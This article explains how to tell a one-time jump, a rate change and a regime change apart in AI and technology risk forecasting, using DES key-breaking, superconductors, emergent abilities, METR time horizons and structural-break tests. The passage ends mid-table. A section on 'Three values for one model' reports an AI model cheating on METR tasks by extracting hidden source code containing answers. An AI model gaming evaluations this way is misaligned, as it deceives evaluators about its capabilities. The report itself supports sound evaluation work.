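# Telling a Regime Change from a Gradual Trend in Technology Risk Forecasting

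## What counts as a trend, a break and a new regime

Technology risk forecasting estimates how much harm a technology will do, who will cause it and how soon, so that governments, companies and the people who run defences can prepare. Most forecasts rely on a trend, which is the path a measure would follow if its past rate of change continued. When several capabilities improve quickly within a few months, forecasters must decide whether to keep the old forecast and add the new figures to it, or to drop some of its assumptions.

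People who argue about that choice often confuse three claims. A *jump* occurs when a new system scores far above the line through the earlier scores, whatever happens to the rate afterwards. A *rate change* occurs when scores keep climbing faster than they used to, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models as a straight line that steepens in a given year. A *regime change* concerns the threat environment, meaning who can do serious harm, by what means and at what cost, and what defenders can do about it. It is a lasting change in the relations that produce harm, so that forecasts built on the old relations fail (historians of military revolutions argue over much the same distinction). Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence, and sometimes no evidence, for the others.

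### Capability, threat and harm

A capability is something a system can do, usually measured by a test. A threat also requires someone who wants to use the capability and a target that cannot stop them. Harm is the damage that results.

Defence analysts have long distinguished capability from intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces their standard formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, in which perceived threat equals estimated capability times estimated intent. Because the two are multiplied, perceived threat is zero if either is zero. Greenhough's example is the end of the Cold War, when the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent but not the capability.

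Recent work on AI misuse uses a longer product. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the attempts further, into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. They call capability assessments an "imperfect proxy" for risk, as a hypothetical attack illustrates. If the attack has three steps that must all succeed, with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, about 8 attempts in 1,000 succeed. An AI system that made the first two steps certain would raise this only to 10 in 1,000, even though it would get a perfect score on a test of those two steps. A system that only raised the chance of the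 last step from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase successes to 81 in 1,000.

Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological weapons, where AI can supply information more easily than laboratory skill. They add that it is reassuring only while the hard steps stay hard. The reassurance also depends on the easy steps having already been easy. If the first step had started with a 0.09 chance of success, making it certain would have raised the overall success rate about elevenfold, even with a weak last step, though from a starting rate of less than one in 1,000.

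Threat can also change while capability stays the same. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, describes how this might happen during a plateau, as computing power keeps getting cheaper, more institutions come to depend on AI, and regulators relax. The world is then more exposed when the next advance arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which capability advances rapidly inside laboratories but outsiders see little of it until the developers decide to deploy.

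### Lines, doublings and logarithmic scales

A linear trend adds the same amount in each period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor in each period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. The usual measure of an exponential rate is the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so anything that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years.

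*How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* applies that calculation to the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the same thousandfold gain to happen in six months, the horizon would have to double about every two and a half weeks, which gives a sense of how large a break some warnings require.

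Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, whether the key is short or long. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated how long an attacker would need to find a key by trying every possibility. A $10,000 machine of the day could find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes on average. The same machine would take a year and a half on average to find a 56-bit key, because the 16 extra bits multiply the number of possible keys by 65,536.

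On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100, and an exponential trend is a straight line. Key length in bits is already a logarithmic scale. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, so a defender needs about 14 additional bits to offset 20 years of growth in attackers' power.

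What a chart appears to show depends on its scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post from Princeton CITP, revisits its author's earlier argument that exponential inputs can yield less than exponential performance, which used the steady linear rise of chess programs' Elo ratings as evidence. Some readers objected that linear gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality. The objection has some merit, because a fixed gap in Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. But nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether odds or points are the better measure of "quality". The series 10, 20, 40, 80 accelerates on an ordinary scale and rises steadily on a logarithmic one, so a forecaster who reports a rate change has to name the scale, and should preferably have chosen it before looking at the new result.

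### The three claims in small numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a hacking tool's score on a test has risen by 10 points a year, and each point has corresponded to two successful attacks a year. The first three years are the same in every row.

| Case | Score, years 1 to 6 | Attacks, years 1 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend continues | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 |
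| Jump only | 10, 20, 30, 55, 65, 75 | 20, 40, 60, 110, 130, 150 |
| Rate change only | 10, 20, 30, 43, 56, 69 | 20, 40, 60, 86, 112, 138 |
| Regime change only | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 400, 480 |

With the jump, the year 4 score is 15 points above the line, and growth then returns to 10 points a year. With the rate change, no single result looks remarkable (43 against an expected 40), but the gap from the old line keeps growing. In both cases each point still corresponds to two attacks, so anyone who knows the new score can calculate the number of attacks.

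In the last row, the scores rise in a straight line. In year 5, the tool passes 45 points, the level at which a common defence stops working, and each point now goes with eight attacks instead of two. A forecaster who watched only the scores would miss this change.

### A smooth curve that crosses a critical level

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, is close to the case in the last row. Blaze and colleagues estimated that an attacker with $10,000, who needed a year and a half to break DES in 1996, would need less than a week ten years later. The time needed falls along a curve with no bend. Whether DES still protects a given secret depends on how long it must stay secret. A bank transfer needs protection only briefly, while a company's strategic plan needs it for a few years, so the same curve crosses the critical level at different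 dates for different users.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a privacy and free-speech non-profit, announced that a machine costing less than $250,000 had found a DES key in 56 hours. The previous record in that series of public contests was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. This looks like a jump of about seventeenfold in the contest record, but there was no jump in the cost of searching for keys, because the 1996 group had already calculated that $300,000 of custom chips would do the job in three hours. Dr. Dobb's Journal (1998) described the chip technology as old and boring. Yet Whitfield Diffie, one of the 1996 group, said that with this machine "the game changes forever", and he had a point, because a small organisation could now break DES discreetly.

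A regime change is a failure of particular relations, and the forecaster should say which ones. The organisations still buying DES products were relying on a simple relation, "DES keeps secrets", and that relation failed. A model that included search costs and the lifetimes of secrets would have predicted all this, so relative to that model no regime had changed.

Chess is a gentler example. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* repeats an observation by Andy Jones of Anthropic, an AI company, that engines gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 expected to lose 90% ten years later. These figures don't quite agree, because by the standard Elo formula that reversal takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at 50 points a year. Even so, a steady gain in rating does produce a fairly quick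 change in who wins. It is less clear that harm from AI depends on a contest like this, with one rating on each side.

Defences also change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts AI capability and the capability to control it on a common scale and notes that the gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster, whether or not that growth is smooth. A widening gap alone does not show that control is inadequate or that AI capability will ever cross a dangerous level. To show that, the forecaster has to know where the level is.

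### What hangs on the answer

Which past data remain useful depends on the kind of change. After a jump, the old growth rate is still the best guide to future growth, and only the starting point changes. After a rate change, older scores are misleading about the speed of growth. After a regime change, past scores may predict future scores as well as before, but the record of past harm is no longer a good guide to future harm. In the table of invented data, the forecast of the year 5 score is exact, but the forecast of attacks is too low by a factor of four.

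The choice of comparison period can hide a break. Anterola and colleagues want to detect when AI progress runs at five times its past rate, and they require a fixed baseline, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If the baseline rolled forward each year, steady acceleration would raise it along with the current rate, and no break would ever appear. The longer window gives a more precise slope, while the shorter one gives a slope closer to recent practice, so the choice between them affects whether progress counts as a break. Using a baseline from two older Anthropic models, they estimate that progress leading up to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model at the centre of a dispute in 2026, ran at 2.66 times the old rate. This finding leaves the question of harm open.

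The right width for the forecast range also depends on the diagnosis. Uncertainty about a jump shifts the whole line up or down by a fixed amount, while uncertainty about the growth rate compounds. Over two years, for example, a doubling time of eight months gives a factor of 8, and a doubling time of four months gives 64. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves, which level off, to data that others had read as exponential. The two kinds of curve agree fairly well about the past but diverge soon after it. The paper forecast a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough came. The Mythos Preview result, which came two months later and used a different measure, points the other way, but it remains true that a good fit guarantees little. When the regime itself is in doubt, the forecast should list the separate outcomes instead of widening the range.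 In the invented example, an honest forecast for year 5 is "about 100 attacks, or about 400", because the average of 250 describes neither outcome.

The kind of change also affects whether existing defences remain a sound plan. A jump uses up some of the safety margin at once, and a rate change uses it up sooner than planned. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a self-sustaining acceleration could compress generations of AI progress into short periods, and that the costs of adjusting may rise with the pace. Once a regime has changed, more of the same defence may not help. With DES, the forecast of attackers' computing power needed no rebuilding, but it showed that defenders should abandon 56-bit keys. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for new systems, at little extra cost.

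### Starting from continuity, starting from abrupt change

Analysts bring different expectations to new evidence, and both sides have reasons. Those who expect continuity can cite past trends. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress. The notable exception to its steady growth was a four-year jump in 2008. Those who expect continuity can also cite the time it takes to improve applications through real-world use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his view that many applications have to fail in real conditions before they improve, which means waiting for data and for people willing to be test subjects.

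The main argument for abrupt change is feedback. If AI systems take over much of AI research, each generation could speed up the next, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists another argument, along with its weaknesses, that starts from human brains. Fairly small differences in brain size seem to go with large differences in some skills, so much larger artificial "brains" might bring very large differences in skill. The counterargument is that evolution was not optimising for the things humans turned out to excel at, so the comparison may be a poor guide to what happens when engineers do optimise for them.

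Progress that surprises forecasters isn't necessarily a break, because a smooth trend also surprises people who have misjudged its slope. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance to an AI gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is good evidence that skilled forecasters can underrate progress, but much weaker evidence of a break.

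Some of the disagreement comes from treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* aims to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, where no point on the face is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that a small group or an AI system could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered this less likely.

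Critics had described the philosopher William MacAskill as believing that trends would continue undisturbed. He rejected that description in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects "massive acceleration", and his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one. AI capabilities could change only slightly from month to month during that year, and a forecaster who extended the old trend would still end the year two to four years of progress behind.

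## Measuring how far a result departs from the past trend

Suppose an index of AI capability has gained 15 points a year, and a new system scores 10 points more than the trend predicted for its release date. Ten points divided by 15 points a year is two-thirds of a year, so the system is about eight months ahead of the trend. On an index that gained only 2 points a year, the same 10 points would put the system five years ahead. Converting the excess into time lets forecasters compare measures that have different units. It also shows roughly how much preparation time defenders have lost.

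AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies this conversion to the history of technology, from pyramids to chess programs. The researchers wanted to know how common jumps are, as a starting point for judging whether AI progress will contain one.

### From a data series to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lays out the steps. The researchers pick an area, such as cotton ginning, and a specific metric, such as the cotton ginned per person per day. For each data point they decide what the trend had been up to then, which means choosing a shape (linear or exponential), a starting year and a yearly rate. Then they work out how long the old trend would have needed to produce the latest gain, and subtract the time that actually passed:

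*years ahead = (progress since the last point ÷ past yearly rate) − years since the last point*

In one example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the metric is 95 years ahead of the trend. The trend predicted 610 units by now, and the excess of 190 units, at 2 units a year, is also 95 years. For an exponential trend, the lead is measured in doublings. A result four times the predicted value is two doublings ahead, or two years if the metric doubles every year.

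AI Impacts records a jump only if it is at least ten years ahead of the past trend, and calls it "large" if it is at least a hundred years ahead. Those thresholds suit trends that run for centuries. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that did much to start the current boom in neural networks, fell short of ten years on every version of the error rate that AI Impacts tried, though there were only two years of earlier competition data to compare it with. On a measure that doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would be a gain of more than 100,000-fold, so forecasters of AI need a threshold in months.

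The method depends a good deal on judgement. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and switches to a faster one only after two in a row. A metric that stands still for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once is exactly on trend, so catching up late doesn't count as a departure. A researcher also decides whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. When the past data are sparse or erratic, a point that misses the best-guess line shouldn't be very surprising.

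### Superconductors, 1911 to 1993

Superconductors carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, at about 4 kelvins (K) above absolute zero. By 1986 the record temperature was 35 K, a rise of 31 K in 75 years, or 0.41 K a year. The ceramic that set the 1986 record was already 26 years ahead of the earlier trend. It was more surprising to theorists, because the accepted theory appeared to rule out superconduction above about 30 K.

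A year later another ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K. At the past trend of 0.41 K a year, this 58 K gain would have taken 141 years. It took one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records a jump of 140 years. The material also passed 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is a much cheaper coolant than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

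A third ceramic reached 105 K in the same year, 12 K above the 93 K result. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 29 years. AI Impacts counts it as only ten years of progress, which implies a past rate of about 1.2 K a year. That is the average rate since 1911 if the 93 K result is included, so a jump raises the baseline for measuring later results. Progress also stayed fast, at 5.7 K a year by AI Impacts' estimate, or fourteen times the old rate, so this was a rate change as well as a jump.

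### Why ten large jumps are not a base rate

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that each put some metric robustly more than a century ahead of its past trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) and nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive. Another 53 events produced smaller jumps, or jumps from a less clear trend. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. This pattern comes from a quick look at the data, but it is some reason to expect faster progress after a jump.

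Twelve of the 38 trends contain a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. This share is not an estimate for technologies in general, because most of the cases were included on the suspicion that they were abrupt. AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good ones, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It treats its count as a loose upper bound, though it examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps in them.

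Even within the collection, the frequency of jumps depends on whether they are counted per trend, per data point or per year. Robust jumps of more than a century occur in 32% of the trends, at 1.4% of new data points, and about once per thousand years of an average trend. None of these figures is the probability that the next AI result will be a jump.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the past trend in explosive power per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, on admittedly weak evidence. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was around 400 years ahead in tonnage but, according to Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, about 40 years ahead in length. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.3 for trends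 in how well a product did its main job. The ratio is rough because there were only six trends of the second kind, but it is a reason for caution with AI tests, most of which measure one part of what an attacker or a researcher would need.

The size of a departure also depends on the curve used to describe the past trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the *Great Eastern* 400 years ahead by assuming exponential growth. Warship sizes had been growing faster than that, along a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the ship is 11 or 13 years ahead, and it could hardly have been more, because the curve passes every possible ship size about a decade later. Similarly, the 93 K superconductor is 140 years ahead if the earlier rise from 4 K to 35 K is treated as linear, but about 33 years ahead if it is treated as exponential. The straight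 line describes the earlier data better, but a forecaster has to make that argument before quoting the 140-year figure.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Between 2022 and 2024, language model researchers argued about whether apparent jumps in ability were real. They measured the trend against model size or training computation instead of time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. In one of the dozens of cases the paper collected, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and the score then rose steeply in larger versions.

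In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. To see how, suppose a task has ten independent steps, and each larger model is slightly more likely to get any one step right. One scoring rule gives credit for each correct step, while another gives a point only if all ten are correct, so its expected score is the chance of getting one step right raised to the tenth power.

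| Model | Partial credit: steps correct | All-or-nothing: whole task correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

The same models are all exactly on trend when scored with partial credit, but with all-or-nothing scoring the ability seems to appear suddenly at about model 4. A straight line through the first three all-or-nothing scores predicts 4.2% for model 4, so the model appears nearly five generations ahead of trend. Assuming exponential growth instead gives a prediction of 15%, so model 4 appears slightly behind.

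Small tests make this worse. On a test of 50 questions, model 2 has about a three in four chance of getting none right and so scoring the same as a model with no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters of the answer were wrong, the steep rise became gradual. When they added more test questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance. Wei and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that scoring rules might produce such jumps, but thought this an incomplete explanation because they saw similar jumps on multiple-choice questions.

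Later work has given both sides some support. Wei argued in 2023 that people often care about the strict score, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. That argument applies fairly strongly to attacks in which every step must succeed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against how well each model predicts text. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality. The bend remained under a smoother scoring rule, so scoring does not explain every case. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task and could then predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

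Forecasters can usually predict when the next model will improve better from partial-credit scores, but all-or-nothing scores are usually more closely related to harm. A steep rise in an all-or-nothing score can therefore be important even if the underlying skill has not jumped.

### Time horizons at the edge of the test

Saturation causes trouble at the top of the scale, as scoring rules do at the bottom. A test no longer separates systems when their scores are close to the maximum. If one system scores 96% and the next scores 99%, the chart rises by only three points, even though the second system makes a quarter as many errors.

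METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons, which have no fixed maximum. It gives each system about 230 tasks, most of them in software, with several attempts at each. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)*

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is one half. The slope describes how sharply success falls off around that point.

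The horizon can in principle be any length, but none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of those, relying on estimates for the rest. By February 2026 METR described the set as nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

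Near that ceiling, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on only the private tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of published research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

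If the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better than it actually did. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. There were no tasks longer than 30 hours, so no data constrained the curve beyond that point.

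In March 2026 METR corrected a related mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep slopes that made all the curves too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is small, about a third of a doubling or a month or two of progress at recent rates, but the error made recent progress look faster than it was. Estimates of how long humans need for the tasks may have a similar effect, because the longest estimates are disproportionately overestimates. METR's rough adjustments for this problem reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but they are very uncertain.

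Changing the tasks matters more. In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and remeasured 14 older models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The gap grew by almost two doublings although neither model had changed, mostly because of the change in tasks and ordinary noise between runs. Plotting GPT-4's old value alongside GPT-5's new one would have mixed results from two different tests.

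### Three values for one model

The scoring rule can matter more than the tasks. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also reported results with them discarded and with them counted as successes.

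The last column of the table compares each value with a simple prediction. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, so if horizons double every four months, the trend value for late June is about 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against the 24-hour prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4 months behind |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6 months ahead |
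| Success | over 270 hours | not reported | 14 months ahead or more |

The same runs by the same model can therefore support a slowdown, a moderate jump or a very large jump. METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The predicted 24 hours is beyond the 16-hour limit, so these tasks could not have confirmed even that the trend had continued.

METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend was sensible for a safety judgement made in June, but it would make citing that judgement as evidence that the trend held circular.

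METR has since raised the ceiling on what it can measure, as described in its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The mix of checkable and open-ended tasks will therefore affect how large the next advance appears.

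### Before calling a result a jump

The first step is to check that only the system has changed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, but 62.7% with neutral supporting software. The higher score came from a setup that rival developers cannot use, so comparing it with rivals' scores from the neutral setup would overstate Astra's lead by 37 points. The tasks, the treatment of cheating, and the time or computation allowed per attempt also need checking. If any of these has changed, the remedy is to run an older system under the new conditions, as METR did in January.

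Scores near either end of a test's scale can make a departure from the trend hard to measure. If the earlier systems all scored near zero, a partial-credit score or a larger set of questions may reveal a gradual rise. If the new system scores near the top, the test can establish little more than a minimum level of ability.

The excess also has to be large compared with the usual scatter around the trend. On the 15-points-a-year index, an excess of 10 points is large if results normally land within 4 points of the line, but unremarkable if they normally miss by 10. In a January 2026 note published by METR, a main author of its original paper warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* goes further and complains that METR's error bars overlap even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the second is obviously more capable.

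The complaint that the error bars are wide is fair, but their overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the two models perform equally well. The bars mostly reflect chance in which tasks were included. Both models faced largely the same tasks, so comparing them task by task removes much of that chance variation. A forecaster who wants to know whether a new model beats the last one should ask for that comparison.

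Forecasters should choose the metric and the curve, like the scale, before the result comes in. Someone who watches 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If it is too late to choose in advance, the next best option is to try the reasonable alternatives and report the range. For the index, suppose the past rate could be anywhere from 12 to 18 points a year and the 10-point excess could be off by 4 points either way. The new system is then 4 to 14 months ahead of the trend, a wide range around the estimate of about eight months.

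## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

One result far above the old trend line may be only a one-time jump. Later results are needed to show whether the rate has changed, so a forecaster has to compare growth before and after some date. Economists have long had this problem with wages, prices and output, and AI forecasters have borrowed their tests for a structural break, which is a change in a model's parameters at some date. For a straight trend line, the parameters are its level and slope.

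### One line or two

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960. It compares a single line through all the results with two separate lines, one before a chosen date and one after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. For each line, the forecaster squares the distance between every result and the line and adds up the squares. The total is the residual sum of squares (RSS), and a smaller RSS means a closer fit. Then

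*F = ((RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) ÷ k) ÷ (RSS of two lines ÷ (n − 2k))*

where *n* is the number of results and *k* is the number of parameters in each line, which is 2 here. The first part is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the second is the scatter that remains.

Suppose a capability index has these invented scores over eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
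| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 13 | 17 | 27 | 43 | 63 | 77 | 97 | 123 |

Every score is 3 points above or below a line that rises by 10 points a year until year 4 and by 20 points a year from then on. A single line through all eight scores leaves an RSS of 334. Separate lines for years 1 to 4 and years 5 to 8 reduce it to 72, so F is (262 ÷ 2) ÷ (72 ÷ 4), or 7.3. If the rate had not changed and the scatter were normally distributed, F would exceed 6.9 only 5% of the time. A forecaster who suspected year 4 before seeing the data can therefore reject a constant rate, but only just, even though the growth rate doubled, because there are only eight scores.

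### Searching for the date

Forecasters seldom know the date in advance. They look at a chart, notice a bend and test there, or they let a computer try every date. If each line needs at least three results, the example has three possible dates:

| Last year of the first line | RSS of two lines | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 46 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 72 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 110 | 4.1 |

The highest F, 12.6, is at year 3, a year before the real break. It also needs a stricter threshold, because the largest of three values is more likely to be high by chance than a single value chosen in advance. A simple correction is to test each date at a third of the usual 5% level, which raises the threshold from 6.9 to 13.5. A forecaster who searched all three dates would then find no significant break. One who named year 4 in advance would find one, because that year's F of 7.3 only has to exceed 6.9.

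In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the largest F when there is no break. His test is called the sup-F test. In a large sample with two parameters free to change, searching the middle 70% of the data raises the 5% threshold from 3.0 to about 5.9. Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, but in a trend line that variable is time, so forecasters do better to simulate their own. They generate thousands of series without a break, find the largest F in each, and count how often it exceeds the largest F from the real data.

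In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the break dates that give the smallest total RSS. The forecaster then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would, using a stricter threshold for each additional break. Each segment needs enough results to estimate its own trend line. Series of leading AI models often have only 15 to 20 results, enough for one break or perhaps two.

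### Forty tests on one scale, and many false alarms

A test for a rate change needs a long series, and most AI tests saturate within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining 38 tests into one index. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumes that

*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

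A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and the slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable values, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The zero point is arbitrarily set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

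The researchers simulated an acceleration to find out how soon such an index would reveal it. In a typical simulation, hundreds of simulated models each took a random quarter of 30 tests, and their capabilities began to grow faster at the start of 2027. The detector rebuilt the index from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend at the best-fitting date, and raised an alarm if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Larger accelerations made little difference to detection time, but raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

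But when the researchers simulated progress with no acceleration, the detector still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This is probably partly because the detector searches for the best date without adjusting its threshold for that search. Even if it never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. A forecaster who had given a doubling a 10% chance should raise that to about 23% after an alarm, which is enough reason to investigate but not to conclude that progress has accelerated. The paper likewise recommends using the detector as a monitor whose alarms need supporting evidence.

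Applied to real models, the method puts a break in April 2024. The index grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, an increase by a factor of 1.95. This fell just short of the factor of 2 that the researchers had required for a detection. Such a narrow miss is poor evidence that nothing changed, and METR's time horizons also show faster growth. The paper's conversion from index units to time horizons turns the two slopes into doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. The agreement with METR is weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper derived this conversion from METR's own data.

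The fitted break also predates the models to which the paper attributes much of the faster progress. These are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the break. Either the fitted date is some months too early or something else started the acceleration.

Epoch now publishes the index on a different scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch found that the top score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 update put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, up from GPT-5's 150 thirteen months earlier, a rise of about 16 points a year. The faster rate that began in 2024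 has therefore lasted more than two years, as it must if the rate of progress really changed, and the index shows little sign of a second change.

### A doubling time for every starting year

A forecaster can also look for a rate change by fitting the trend again from a later starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) does this for the 50% time horizon, and the answers differ a great deal:

| Results counted from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
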